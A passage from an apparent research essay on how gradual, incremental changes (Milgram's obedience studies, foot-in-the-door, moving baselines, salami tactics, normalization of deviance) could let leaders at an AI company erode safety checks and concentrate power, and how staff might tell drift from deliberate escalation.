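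Haslam and Reicher base part of their case on the four prompts used in Milgram's experiments. The first three, which are requests or appeals to the needs of the experiment, generally worked. The fourth is a plain order, and participants who heard it refused. If participants had surrendered to authority, the order should have worked best. Haslam and Reicher also asked social psychologists and students to judge how strongly a participant in each of 15 of Milgram's conditions would have identified with the experimenter and with the learner. Obedience was higher where the raters expected participants to identify with the experimenter.

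Grzyb and Dolinski find this evidence weak. They point out that the fourth prompt contradicted an earlier promise that participants could leave at any time, so people may have rebelled against the broken promise rather than the order. In Milgram's most cited condition, the expert raters thought participants would identify more with the learner, yet obedience was among the highest he recorded. Other researchers told participants that the study was a commercial marketing test and found as much obedience as when they presented it as science. Participants gave many different reasons in interviews, and their distress is hard to reconcile with willing support.

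The last objection is weaker than the others. A person can believe in a project and still hate what it requires, and someone who did not care about the experiment's purpose could easily have ended the distress by quitting. The marketing result is a stronger objection, although participants may have felt loyal to the professor in front of them regardless of his study's purpose.

A third explanation is that people dread the confrontation. Milgram noted that participants feared seeming arrogant or rude if they broke off in front of the experimenter. Grzyb and Dolinski cite an analysis of his conditions in which an average of 54.61% of participants went to the end when stopping required them to start an open clash, compared with 11.25% when it didn't. A more recent Polish experiment with 160 people also found that people obey more when the authority is physically close, according to Medical Xpress'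 *Proximity to authority promotes obedience* (2024).

These explanations imply different strategies for a leader who wants staff to go along with something wrong. If Gilbert is right, the leader should divide the plan into many small steps. If Haslam and Reicher are right, the leader mainly needs a cause that staff believe in, and might get away with quite large steps. If the fear of confrontation matters most, the leader should make sure that nobody can refuse without a confrontation. A leader could do all three, and the experiments do not separate the explanations well enough to show which would matter most.

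### Doubts about the original experiments

Gina Perry, a co-author of *Meta-Milgram*, and other critics have gone back to Milgram's laboratory records and raised two main problems. Some participants suspected that the shocks were fake, and those who kept pressing for that reason were not obeying an order to hurt someone. The procedure was also less uniform than the published account implied. The experimenter sometimes went beyond the four prompts and argued with people who wanted to stop, and the recordings show a change to the procedure that Milgram tried, dropped and never reported.

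Both problems make the famous 65% a poor estimate of how many people would obey in general, but they weaken the broader finding less. Milgram's participants rated the pain of the last shocks at an average of 13.42 on a 14-point scale. Few people who were sure the shocks were fake would have rated them that high, although participants gave these ratings to the man who had just run the experiment. In Grzyb and Dolinski's two Polish studies, 87.5% (2017) and 84% (2025) of participants pressed all ten switches, and the researchers report that none of the people they counted doubted that the shocks were real. *Shock Treatment* (2015) found a similar pattern when it restaged several of Milgram's variants, though with only 14 people. All of them went to at least 195 volts, and the variants that had produced stronger shocks for Milgram did so again.

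The archive matters more for the argument about small steps, because if the experimenter improvised arguments to keep people in their seats, persuasion caused some of the obedience that Gilbert attributed to the small steps between switches.

### The foot in the door

Evidence from outside the Milgram tradition comes closer to isolating the effect of a small first request. Salespeople have long believed that a customer who agrees to something minor will then agree to something bigger. Psychologists call making the small request first the foot-in-the-door technique. Freedman and Fraser tested it in California in *Compliance without Pressure* (1966). In their first experiment, they telephoned women at home and asked a few questions about household soap. Days later, they asked whether a team of men could spend two hours in the house listing the products in it. About 53% of the women who had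 answered the questions agreed, compared with 22% of those who heard only the large request.

In the second experiment, different people made the two requests. Among residents who had put up a small sign about safe driving, 76% later agreed to have a large, ugly one in their front yard, compared with 17% of people who had received no earlier request. This suggests that people were not just being polite to a familiar caller. The samples were narrow, however: the first experiment drew on 156 housewives in Palo Alto, and the second analyzed 105 women and 7 men, according to Macmillan Learning's close reading of the paper.

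Later studies found smaller and less dependable effects. *Does a "Foot-in-the-Door" Get You in or out?* (1974) tested 151 people and found that an easy first request made them less likely to agree to the second, as though they had already done their share. Most researchers counted whether people said yes, not whether they followed through. When Cialdini and Ascani measured follow-through in 1976, they found no effect. Yu-kai Chou, who writes about marketing and motivation, describes the average effect as small and dependent on circumstances. He also reports a replication in Poland and Ukraine that found the effect in only one of the two countries in 2003 and in neither by 2013.

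After reviewing the experiments and several meta-analyses, Burger (1999) argued in *The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure* that the results are mixed because a first request sets off several processes at once. A person who agrees may come to see themselves as someone who supports the cause, and may want to stay consistent. They may also resent the pressure, or look to what others are doing. Some of these processes make a second yes more likely and others make it less likely, so the outcome depends on which are stronger in a given case.

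The most relevant study for an organization that proceeds by small steps over months is one that tested delay. In *When Manipulation Backfires*, Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger (1999) had either the same person or a new one make the larger request, either immediately or two days later. Participants were more likely to agree than a control group in three of the four conditions, so in at least one condition they were still more likely to agree after two days to think.

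### What carries over to salaried experts

Milgram's participants had minutes to decide. He noted that they had nobody to consult in the closed setting and no clear idea of what a psychologist could properly ask. Employees of an AI company usually have days or weeks, colleagues to ask, and professional standards of their own, which should make refusal easier. Time alone is a weak protection, though, since NASA's engineers had years to reconsider the O-rings and used much of that time to build a case for flying.

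The chance to talk with colleagues probably matters more. In Milgram's experiments, obedience fell when others supported the participant in refusing or when two experimenters disagreed. Staff cut off from other teams, like those in the OpenBrain scenario, are more like a participant alone with the experimenter.

Pay can make refusing harder or easier. A volunteer who walked out of Milgram's laboratory kept his $4.50, while an employee who refuses may lose a salary, shares and a career. But payment also seems to weaken the foot-in-the-door effect, because people who act for a reward have less reason to conclude that they believe in what they did. Staff who see a task as just part of the job may find it easier to refuse the next one than colleagues who took it on out of conviction. Many people join AI companies because they believe in the mission, and engaged followership may better explain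 their behavior.

Participants in the laboratory were also free to leave, but most stayed. An employee who resigns no longer takes part in the scheme, but it may continue without them.

The largest difference from Milgram's experiment is that employees in a gradual power grab may never hear a victim object, because the people who would lose from it are outside the company and do not know what is happening. The learner's demand to be let out gave Milgram's teachers their clearest reason to stop. In his pilot study, where the teacher heard nothing from the learner, everyone continued to the end. Employees may also never carry out the harmful act themselves. One person grants access, another changes a setting and a third signs an approval. This resembles the condition in which someone else pressed the switch and 92.5% of teachers continued to the end.

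Closer contact with the people affected might make someone more likely to refuse, but the evidence is weak. In their 2025 experiment, Grzyb and Dolinski had some participants spend about eight minutes teaching the learner before testing him. Nine of those 40 refused to finish, compared with four of the 40 who had not taught him, a difference that could be due to chance. The participants who had taught him did need significantly more prompting. In the 2017 experiment, half of the 40 participants expected to swap places with the learner afterwards, and they obeyed as readily as the rest. An employee might likewise help build a system of control even if they expected to live under it.

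Small first steps can also strengthen resistance. A psychology textbook from Macmillan describes French villagers who sheltered Jews during the Second World War. They decided early to resist, without knowing how long the war would last or what would happen to them. Their first acts of resistance, along with their beliefs and each other's company, helped them continue until the war ended. An employee who objects to a minor step has a precedent for objecting to a larger one, and colleagues who heard the first objection know whom to approach about the larger step.

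## How a moving baseline hides the total change

Milgram's teachers read each voltage aloud, so they always knew how far the shocks had risen. Employees of an AI company have no such scale for changes in its practices. They compare a new practice with what they currently regard as normal, and that baseline may have moved since the last change.

### A simple model

A small calculation with invented numbers illustrates how a moving baseline could keep someone from noticing a large change. Suppose a company's practice moves away from its original standard by the same amount, d, at each step. An observer sees the gap between the new practice and their own baseline. Before the next step, they get used to the change, and their baseline moves toward the new practice by a share, λ (lambda), of that gap. If the gap reaches a threshold, T, the observer becomes alarmed.

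After the first step the gap is d. The baseline closes part of it, leaving (1 − λ)d, and the second step adds another d. Repeating this gives the gap after n steps:

gap = (d/λ)(1 − (1 − λ)^n)

As the steps continue, the gap levels off at d/λ. By then, the baseline moves almost as far as practice does with each step, so the observer keeps seeing the same moderate difference however far the company has moved from its original practice. The table shows the gap when each step has size 1.

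| Steps taken | Gap from a fixed reference | Gap when λ = 0.1 | Gap when λ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.71 | 2.31 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.10 | 3.05 |
| 7 | 7 | 5.22 | 3.47 |
| 10 | 10 | 6.51 | 3.77 |
| 20 | 20 | 8.78 | 3.99 |

Suppose each step moves practice by one unit, and observers become alarmed when practice is 5 units from their baseline. An observer with a fixed baseline becomes alarmed at step 5. If the baseline shifts a tenth of the way toward current practice after each step, the observer becomes alarmed at step 7. If it shifts a quarter of the way, the observer never becomes alarmed, because the gap never exceeds 4 units. After 20 steps, practice has moved 20 units, four times the single jump that would have alarmed that observer.

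In general, an observer whose baseline adapts is never alarmed if the step size d is no larger than λT, where λ is the fraction of the gap the observer closes at each step and T is the alarm threshold. A leader can therefore avoid notice more easily when the steps are smaller or the observer adapts faster. If the leader halves each step to 0.5, even the observer who closes only a tenth of the gap is never alarmed. The observer with a fixed reference is still alarmed after the same total change, but at step 10 instead of step 5.

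Waiting longer between steps also helps the leader if people adapt as time passes. Suppose an observer's baseline moves 10% of the way toward current conditions each month. One step a month would cause alarm at the seventh step. With one step every three months, the baseline closes about 27% of the gap before the next step, so the gap levels off at about 3.7 steps, which is too small to cause alarm.

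Even a sudden jump can stop seeming alarming. A jump of 6 would immediately alarm the observer whose baseline closes a quarter of the gap each round, but if nothing else changed, the gap would shrink to 4.5 after one round. An employee who waits to see whether anyone else objects may soon feel that the matter isn't worth raising.

Employees probably adapt at different speeds, which gives a company some protection. Those who adapt slowly may become alarmed and report a change that everyone around them regards as normal. But their colleagues may think they are overreacting.

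The model treats every change as a distance on one scale, but some changes are differences in kind, such as when Milgram's learner asked to be let out. A person might notice such a change however gradual the steps leading to it were. The model also assumes that the observer sees every step, which staff on separate teams may not.

### Experiments on gradual misconduct

*When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009) reports the experiment closest to this model. Gino and Bazerman had in mind people such as auditors, who approve a client's accounts every year and may judge them against the previous year's. They predicted that an auditor would be more likely to approve illegal accounts if the client had stretched the rules a little further each year than if it had suddenly broken them.

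In the first study, 76 people looked at photographs of a jar of pennies and approved or rejected someone else's estimate of the money in it. To approve an estimate, participants had to sign a statement that they honestly believed it was accurate to within 10%. They earned 4% of each estimate they approved and nothing for those they rejected. The computer checked one decision in ten and fined them $5 if they had approved an estimate that was too far off. Approving a $14 estimate therefore earned 56 cents and risked an average fine of 50 cents, so participants had little financial reason to prefer either answer.

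The jar always held about $10. Half the participants saw accurate estimates for ten rounds, then a jump to about $14. The other half saw estimates rise by about 40 cents a round to the same level. From round 11 to round 16, both groups saw identical estimates, all far too high. Participants who had seen the gradual rise approved 52% of them, compared with 24% for those who had seen the jump. Among those who had seen the jump, approval rose from 3% in round 11 to 37% in round 16. Gino and Bazerman suggested that these participants were either getting used to the inflated estimates or starting to doubt their own judgment.

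Their second study tested whether participants had stopped seeing the inflation. After 12 rounds, 74 new participants estimated the money themselves and earned more if they were accurate. Those who had seen the gradual rise guessed $11.14 on average, compared with $10.23 for those who had seen the jump. The gradual rise seemed to shift people's perception, but only about a quarter of the way to $14. Many had approved figures well above what they believed the amount to be, so a moving baseline could explain only part of their behavior.

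These results are no longer good evidence for the model, although they fit it well. Francesca Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies in the paper, according to Many Co-Authors, a website where researchers who published with her report what they know about the data. Max Bazerman reported there that he had never had access to the raw data. In February 2025 he added that he no longer stood by the paper's claims, after taking part in a direct replication of a representative study that did not confirm the original results.

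Harvard's misconduct findings against Gino appear to concern papers other than the 2009 one. A three-person committee found in 2023 that she had committed research misconduct, according to Poets&Quants (2025), and The Harvard Crimson reports that the university later revoked her tenure. Gino maintains her innocence and has sued Harvard. The news aggregator Particle's *Harvard Revokes Francesca Gino's Tenure Over Data Manipulation Allegations* dates the studies to between 2012 and 2020, which would exclude the 2009 paper. The failed replication is the more direct reason to set that paper aside. It removes the best-known evidence that people notice gradual misconduct less easily than sudden misconduct, though it does not prove that they notice both equally easily.

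*The slippery slope* (Welsh, Ordóñez and colleagues, 2015) examined whether people's own small transgressions lead to larger ones. Big Think quotes figures that appear to come from this research. When participants could cheat in every round, 50% cheated for 25 cents a problem in the first round and 60% cheated for $2.50 a problem in the last. Among people who had no chance to cheat until the last round, only about 30% did. Deirdre Snyder, one of the researchers, told UNC's Kenan-Flagler Business School that people rationalize a minor offense and then feel fine about doing something slightly worse.

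Those figures do not isolate the effect of step size. Only one group had already had chances to cheat, so practice alone might explain the difference. Rationalizing also differs from failing to notice, since a person who tells themselves that "everyone does it" knows what they did. The finding applies better to employees who carry out the steps of a power grab than to colleagues who watch.

Researchers disagree even about whether individuals' conduct worsens gradually. Jacobs's *We Don’t Gradually Glide Into Corrupt Behavior—We Jump Head First* reports that the researchers behind four experiments rejected the idea that people slide into corruption by degrees. If people sometimes jump straight to serious wrongdoing, an organization that watches only for a slow decline could miss it.

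The Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect* describes an experiment from the 2015 research in which the researchers prevented cheating by having people think about risks and bad outcomes just before they had the chance to cheat. If the result holds up, it suggests that employers' reminders may work better at the moment of a decision than in an annual training course, though the researchers tested this on cheating and not on whether people report a colleague or a boss.

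### How quickly unusual weather becomes normal

Better evidence that baselines move comes from climate research. Writers on climate change often compare the public to a frog that stays in slowly heating water until it boils. *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception of climate change* (Moore, Obradovich and colleagues, 2019) calls the story apocryphal (real frogs leave the water as it becomes uncomfortable) but shows that something like it may be true of people.

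Researchers collected 2.18 billion Twitter posts from the continental United States, made between March 2014 and November 2016. For each county and week, they counted posts about the weather and compared the temperature with the average for the same week in 1981–1990. People posted more when the weather was unusual for the place and season. But when a county had been unusually cold at the same time of year for more than about five years in a row, residents no longer posted more about it. Unusual heat seemed to become unremarkable even faster, though that estimate was less precise.

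From this pattern, Moore and colleagues worked out that people's baseline was a weighted average of the weather between two and eight years earlier, with the most weight on the period from two to four years earlier. This baseline behaves much like the one in the model. If temperatures rose by the same amount every year, people would always compare the present with temperatures from a few years earlier, so the gap they saw would stop growing while the total change kept increasing.

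Moore and colleagues applied the estimated baseline to 40 simulations of American temperatures over the rest of this century, assuming high emissions. The warming became very large relative to a fixed baseline of 1981–2010 but stayed only slightly above zero relative to the moving baseline. In an average of 26% of years, the temperature was below the moving baseline, so the weather would seem cool for the time of year.

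To test whether people had stopped posting about the weather because it no longer bothered them, the researchers measured the mood of posts that did not mention it. Extreme temperatures still made those posts more negative after five to ten years of exposure, long after people had stopped remarking on the weather. Their expectations had changed, but they were no more comfortable. If this carries over to workplaces, a manager who asks staff whether anything unusual is happening may hear nothing about a practice that still troubles them, and might learn more by asking what makes them uneasy.

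The study has a weakness as evidence about whether people notice change, because they can stop talking about a change they still know about. A further analysis, which the researchers describe as preliminary, partly answers this. Belief in climate change within a county was related to how far recent temperatures there departed from the moving baseline, even after the researchers accounted for warming since the 1980s. They also note that people may find it harder to get used to storms, floods and other acute events than to average temperatures.

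The five-year figure is for weather, which people experience one season at a time, whereas a new approval rule might affect an engineer every day. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how long AI company staff would take to adapt. Nobody has made a comparable estimate for staff, so λ could be high or low.

People's loyalties may also affect what they see. *Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change*, by Liu, Snell and colleagues, cites a survey in which many Floridians could not detect five years of rising temperatures, and personal beliefs and political affiliation shaped people's sense of risk more than the temperatures did. Employees who trust their leaders might likewise judge their company's direction by that trust when the changes themselves are hard to see.

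### Making gradual change easier to see

In 2025, Liu, Rachit Dubey and their colleagues tested whether a different kind of record could make slow change more obvious. They showed 799 people a graph of winters in a fictional town from 1939 to 2019. Some saw each winter's average temperature, and others saw only whether the local lake had frozen that year. They matched the graphs so that the trend was equally strong in both.

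People who saw the lake record rated the impact of climate change on the town at 7.5 out of 10, compared with 6.6 for those who saw temperatures. The lake group also thought the temperature had risen more, although they had seen no temperature data. Adding a trend line to the temperature graph did not remove the difference. In a later experiment with records from five real lakes, the ratings were 7.76 and 6.71.

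A second experiment, with 398 people, suggested a reason. The researchers generated every graph from a steady trend, with no sudden change, and asked participants whether the pattern clearly changed at any point. Of those who saw the lake record, 73% thought it did, compared with 56% of those who saw temperatures. People who thought they saw a sudden change also rated the impact of climate change higher.

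The researchers then built a statistical model that calculated, for each year, the probability that the pattern had changed that year. The model was also more likely to identify a particular year as the point of change in the lake records than in the temperature records. Temperatures vary from winter to winter, so a slow rise can look like ordinary variation. A yes-or-no record has no such small variations, so when years of "froze" give way to years of "did not freeze", a sudden change in the odds becomes a natural explanation. When the researchers set the model to assume less variation in temperature than there really was, it found sharper changes in the temperature records too.

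For staff at an AI company, the equivalent would be a record of whether the company kept a commitment, such as finishing a safety review before each launch. The number of days each review took might vary too much for anyone to notice a decline. A change from all "yes" entries to mostly "no" would be easier to notice. Staff can base the yes-or-no question on written limits.

Yes-or-no records also have drawbacks. They can make people believe in a sudden break that never happened, and someone who looks for the decision behind it may accuse the wrong person. They also miss any change that doesn't alter the answer. The real lakes in the experiment froze in some winters and not in others, but a lake in a much colder place could warm for decades and still freeze every year. A leader who chose the question could pick one whose answer would stay "yes".

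The main limit of Liu and colleagues' study is that each participant saw the whole 80-year record at once, while people living through a gradual change see one year at a time. They call for experiments that present the data in sequence and test whether yes-or-no records slow people in getting used to a change. For now, their results suggest that a record would help someone who looks back over it, which employees may rarely have a reason to do.

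### When people become more sensitive

People can also grow less tolerant. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues asked participants to sort examples into categories as one category became rarer. When blue dots became rare, participants began to call purple dots blue. They also saw neutral faces as threatening when threatening faces became rare, and judged innocent requests unethical when unethical requests became rare. This continued even when the researchers warned participants about the effect and paid them to resist it.

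These results challenge the model's assumption that the alarm threshold stays the same. At a company where serious misconduct is rare, staff may start to object to milder things. If the threshold of the observer who closes a quarter of the gap each time fell from 5 to 3.5, that observer would become alarmed at step 8 instead of never. A quiet period would make staff more watchful, the opposite of what normalization of deviance predicts.

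The two ideas may be compatible, because in both, people judge an example by what they have seen recently. When Levari and colleagues made bad examples rarer, participants' standards became stricter. In a gradual power grab, questionable requests would become more common, and the same habit could loosen people's standards. Staff would be best placed to object near the start, when such requests are still rare and stand out. But stricter standards also produce false alarms, and colleagues who have heard many complaints about harmless requests may pay less attention to a justified one.

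Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) note that in visual-search experiments, people looking for a target among other objects miss a higher proportion of targets when targets are rare. Searchers become more reluctant to count an ambiguous object as a target, whereas participants who sorted dots in the 2018 research became more willing to call an ambiguous dot blue.

The effect of rarity may therefore depend on the employee's task. Deciding whether each access request is proper is similar to sorting dots, so an employee doing this might become stricter when improper requests are rare. Scanning thousands of routine log entries for a suspicious one is more like visual search, so an employee might miss a larger share of the suspicious entries when they are rare. Neither group of experiments involved employees judging their own leaders, who can also influence how many questionable requests staff see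 and how quickly those requests arrive.

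## Telling unplanned drift from deliberate escalation

In Vaughan's account of Challenger, honest people loosened a standard over several years, and nobody planned the result. A power grab can loosen standards in the same gradual way, but someone intends the result. An employee who compares today's practice with that of three years ago has to work out which of these happened. Accusing leaders of a plot when they only cut corners is unjust and makes colleagues slower to listen next time, while mistaking a plot for carelessness gives the plotter more time.

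### Three explanations for the same changes

Suppose that over two years an AI company shortens its safety tests, restricts who can see the results and lets its chief executive approve exceptions. The company may have learned that some tests were useless and that leaks were a danger. It may have drifted, with each change relieving some immediate pressure and then becoming the starting point for the next. Or the chief executive may have wanted the final arrangement from the start and deliberately introduced it in steps that staff would accept.

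| | Learning from experience | Drift | Engineered escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the steps | The people responsible for the practice, who can say what they learned | Many people, each solving a local problem | A leader or small group, often through subordinates who don't know the purpose |
| What sets their order | When new evidence arrives | Deadlines, budgets and rivals' moves | What staff will accept next, and which checks stand in the way |
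| What happens after an objection | Somebody examines it and may reverse the change | Colleagues cite precedent or the schedule, and the objection lapses | The leader withdraws or renames the step and tries again later, or sidelines the objector |
| What insiders see | Evidence they can check, and some rules getting stricter | Plausible reasons, and nobody who has followed the whole change | Plausible reasons, and the same person gaining control each time |

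Leaders' responses to objections are a better guide than the reasons they give, because staff would hear plausible reasons in all three cases. On the night before the Challenger launch, Mulloy answered an objection by appealing to 24 earlier flights, which is typical of an organization that has drifted. A leader who is deliberately escalating would use the same objection to judge how far to go next time.

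### Salami tactics

Much of the writing on engineered escalation concerns conflicts between states. "Salami tactics" are repeated small gains that one side makes without the other's consent, leaving the other to accept the change or take on the burden of reversing it. The name dates to at least the late 1940s, according to *Salami Tactics* (2021), a study of how states expand without provoking a major war. Mátyás Rákosi, Hungary's Communist leader, claimed to have beaten his domestic rivals by inciting them to abandon larger and larger parts of their own party, slice by slice.

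The economist Thomas Schelling traced the tactic to childhood in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. A child told not to go in the water sits on the bank with his feet in it. Then he stands up, then he wades, and soon his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight. They never said exactly what "in the water" meant, and no single step seemed worth a fight.

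Schelling argued that every commitment has a threshold, usually an unclear one, below which nobody enforces it. No government starts a war because a few drunken soldiers wander across its border. A challenger can therefore intrude slightly and call it an accident if anyone resists. If nobody does, the intrusion becomes a precedent for a larger one. A manager at an AI company could read restricted files and blame a permissions error if anyone asked. So an apology and a prompt retreat are weak evidence of innocence, and staff would learn more by watching whether the same request comes back in another form.

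The tactic sometimes fails. Schelling thought Soviet leaders misjudged how much the United States would tolerate in Cuba. He suggested that defenders who cannot specify every limit may benefit from a reputation for occasionally overreacting. Staff who sometimes objected loudly to a minor exception might have a similar effect, though some of their objections would be false alarms.

In the 2021 study's formal model, a state has the best prospects of getting away with a small gain when the rival would lose a lot by retaliating, the gain is hard to reverse, the step takes little effort, the rival does not fear further steps, and the gain opens the way to more. The chief executive of an AI company could meet several of these conditions just by holding the job. Employees who object risk their salaries and shares, while the chief executive may be able to change a reporting line with one instruction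 and can call the change temporary. Disbanding an oversight team is also easier than rebuilding it.

The parallel is imperfect because the study assumes an enduring rivalry, in which each side expects the other to seek an advantage. Employees usually don't see their leaders as rivals, so they may be less watchful than a government would be.

### Why a series of small gains may go unanswered

People may give way even when they see the whole pattern. Fearon's *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (1996) models two states dividing territory in repeated rounds. In each round, one state demands a new division, and the other accepts it or fights. Territory makes a state stronger, so every concession lowers the conceding state's chance of winning a later war.

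Some invented numbers make the reasoning concrete. Suppose all the territory together is worth 1 unit per round, and each round counts for 10% less than the one before, so that holding everything forever is worth 10. War costs the defender 2 units, and its chance of winning equals its share of the territory. With half the territory, fighting is worth:

0.5 × 10 − 2 = 3

If the defender gives up two percentage points, it enjoys 0.48 this round and can still fight in the next, at slightly worse odds:

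0.48 + 0.9 × (0.48 × 10 − 2) = 3

Giving way is worth as much as fighting, so the defender gives way and then faces the same choice in the next round. After ten rounds, its share has fallen from 50% to 30%. If the rival had demanded all 20 percentage points at the start, giving way would have been worth only 1.2, and the defender would have fought.

Fearon found that a state making concessions to a stronger one loses nearly everything if territory adds a lot to military strength, but that the two sides settle into a stable balance if it adds less. For employees, the resource comparable to territory is the company's need for them. A leader who automates their work reduces that need and gains strength with each step, so staff cannot count on reaching a stable balance.

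*Noisy Screening and Brinkmanship*, a preliminary draft by Gieczewski (2023), applies similar reasoning to an employer who does not know how much a worker will tolerate before quitting. The economist Jean Tirole showed in 2016 that such an employer gains nothing by raising demands gradually, because the best demand on the first day remains the best. Gieczewski added small, temporary changes in how hard the work is or how attractive other jobs are, which the employer cannot see. If the employer starts with a demand that nobody would refuse and raises it slightly, a worker quits only if they were already near their limit and also have an unusually bad day. If limits and bad days are evenly spread, halving the increase halves the employer's gain but cuts the risk of a resignation to a quarter. The employer therefore benefits from small increases and keeps making them.

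In the simplest version of the model, every worker eventually quits. Until then, the workers who remain are those who tolerate the most. Resistance would weaken in the same way at a company whose objectors resign. But the model is about pay and effort, and the worst a worker can do in it is resign. A leader who feared that one employee would go to a regulator would have more reason to stop.

*Unobserved-Offers Bargaining* (Wolitzky, 2022) studies a defender who sees only an imperfect signal of what the other side has taken, such as a new building that could be civilian or military. If both sides can see the signal, the defender can deter large claims by contesting them whenever the signal passes an agreed line. If only the defender sees it, deterrence fails for a large class of strategies. Private unease among employees would similarly give a leader little reason to stop. A log of access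 requests that everyone can read might deter more if staff announced in advance how they would respond to it. But Wolitzky's defender is a single decision-maker, whereas employees would first have to agree among themselves.

### When a leader exploits drift

Salami tactics do not require a plan. The 2021 study includes leaders with broad ambitions who take opportunities as early successes create them. A leader can also take advantage of changes that other people made innocently.

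A hypothetical company requires two signatures for access to the system that trains its models. Under deadline pressure, engineers begin to approve one another's requests with one signature, and forty requests go through this way without anything bad happening. The chief executive notices that nobody enforces the rule and asks for access in the same way, intending to misuse it. To the engineer who signs, this request looks the same as the previous forty.

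This mixed case is the hardest to recognize because the leader's intent changes while the practice stays the same. Staff who look for the start of a plot will find overworked engineers who had honest reasons for taking the shortcut. Unlike the chief executive in Kastner's scenario, the leader does not have to invent a pretext. Colleagues who used the shortcut themselves are poorly placed to object. The leader may only need to decline to repair a broken rule, which leaves little trace. Staff would learn more from finding out who uses the shortcut now, and what it lets them do, than from investigating how it began.

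### The case that AI companies are drifting

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) argues that the conditions for drift already exist at AI companies. It compares Challenger with the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, and identifies four mechanisms.

Production pressure reversed the burden of proof at NASA, and it also shaped the 737 MAX. To compete with Airbus, Boeing modified an old aircraft instead of designing a new one. It added software that could push the nose down in rare situations, then expanded the software's authority and made it rely on a single sensor, judging each change acceptable. Barkett and colleagues think that commercial competition and the rivalry between the United States and China have reversed the burden of proof at AI companies too. Their support is thin,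 because three of the four works they cite date from 2014 to 2018, before today's competition began.

"False assurance from prior success" means treating the absence of disaster as evidence of safety. When a company launches a model without incident, staff may gain confidence in the model and in the tests it passed, even if those tests could not have detected the danger.

At Three Mile Island, operators handled small faults with informal workarounds and did not report them systematically, an example of what Vaughan calls structural secrecy. Barkett and colleagues argue that safety teams, product teams and leaders at AI companies work with different information and incentives, so a warning may never affect a launch. They cite safety researchers who resigned and said publicly that their companies put products first. Those accounts are firsthand, but people who leave in protest are not a representative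 sample of staff.

The fourth mechanism is the erosion of independent oversight. Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis for the American aviation regulator. Similarly, AI companies write, apply and enforce their own safety frameworks, the policies that set out which dangerous capabilities they test for and how they will respond. This comparison is the easiest to verify, but "erosion" describes AI companies poorly because they never had a strong outside regulator.

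Barkett and colleagues chose the three disasters because they are thoroughly documented, and say these cases cannot show how often drift ends in failure. They also admit that resignations and revised safety frameworks are consistent with organizations "learning and adapting under difficult conditions." AI developers know much more about these risks than NASA or Boeing did at a comparable stage. Barkett and colleagues reply that awareness is not enough if the structure stays the same, but concede that this is hard to verify.

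### Testing whether policy revisions follow safety findings or rivals

They propose a partial test but have not yet run it. Researchers would collect successive versions of each company's safety framework and compare the changes with a timeline of events. If companies are learning, revisions should follow new safety information, and capability thresholds should become more precise or stricter. If companies are drifting, revisions should follow competitors' moves, procedures should become more permissive, and clauses that let a company adjust to its rivals should become entrenched.

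The following revision history is invented.

| Revision | Change | Safety information in the month before | Rival's move in the two weeks before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cuts testing from six weeks to four | None | Releases a stronger model |
| 2 | Adds a test for cyberattack skills | Outside evaluators find such skills | None |
| 3 | Permits launch before testing ends if a rival has a similar model | None | Announces a launch date |
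| 4 | Drops a persuasion test | A study finds that the test predicts nothing | None |
| 5 | Cuts testing from four weeks to two | A new tool finds the same faults in half the time | Releases a stronger model |

Revisions 1 and 3 fit drift, and revision 3 also makes competition part of the rules. Revisions 2 and 4 fit learning. Revision 4 does so even though it loosens the framework, so researchers need the timeline as well as the direction of each change. Revision 5 fits both explanations, and only records of what the company discussed at the time could show which is right.

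Three of the four revisions that loosened the framework followed a rival's move, but that could be a coincidence. If rivals made one notable move a month at random times, about 37% of all two-week periods would contain at least one. The chance that at least three of four unrelated revisions would come within two weeks after such a move is about 15%. Researchers would therefore need to study many revisions from several companies, and should judge whether each change is looser or stricter before they see the timeline. They would also have to decide how to count a rival's release that itself bears on safety, for instance by making a dangerous capability widely available.

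Even a clear result would only distinguish learning from drift, and would not rule out deliberate escalation. A leader planning an escalation could loosen the rules whenever a rival's launch provided a reason, which would look like drift, or wait for genuine safety findings, which would look like learning. The most important steps might not appear in the safety framework if they concerned administrative permissions or who reports to whom.

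### What could point to design

Concealment is one possible sign of deliberate escalation. NASA's managers recorded the risks they accepted, because they thought they were acting properly. Companies have legitimate secrets, so secrecy alone proves little. It is more worrying when a leader hides a change from the people whose job is to check it, or gives the board and the staff different reasons for it.

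Another sign is a series of exceptions that favors one person. Production pressure should loosen rules for whoever has a deadline, so it does not explain exceptions that keep increasing the same executive's control, especially when no deadline is near. A chief executive who handles emergencies will receive more exceptions than most people, so it also matters whether those exceptions outlast the emergencies.

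A leader's refusal to restore a suspended check may be the most useful sign of deliberate escalation, because staff can test for it by asking for the check back. Once the emergency has passed, a leader with no hidden purpose usually loses little by restoring the check. If the check was useless, the leader should be able to explain why and accept an equally strong substitute.

None of these signs would prove a plot. Suppose the chance that a leader was engineering a power grab was 1 in 100, and that such a leader was ten times as likely as others to refuse. A refusal would raise that chance to only about 9%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why staff might do better to press for the check than to accuse the leader. Restoring the check would help whether it was lost through drift or removed deliberately.

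Staff also have reason to ask early for a check to be restored, because a leader who still depends on them may agree to a request that the same leader would later refuse. In Svolik's *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes*, a dictator can gain power at the expense of the insiders he governs with, who may deter him by threatening a coup. Boix and Svolik (2009) argue that regular meetings of bodies such as governing councils make those in power more transparent to one another, but that rulers abandon these bodies when the balance of power shifts markedly.

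## How officials and professionals adapt as a democracy is dismantled

The closest historical record of insiders facing a gradual seizure of power comes from judges and civil servants, who have faced a version of the problem that AI company staff might face. An elected leader who removes the checks on their own power one at a time needs officials to draft the orders, apply the new rules and keep working after the government replaces some of their colleagues.

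Political scientists call this process executive aggrandizement. Open coups and blatant election fraud have declined since the Cold War while executive aggrandizement has grown, according to Nancy Bermeo's *On Democratic Backsliding* (2016). It is hard to oppose because the leader acts through elected legislatures and other institutions that democracy's defenders want people to respect. Bermeo also thinks today's forms of backsliding are easier to reverse than the older ones.

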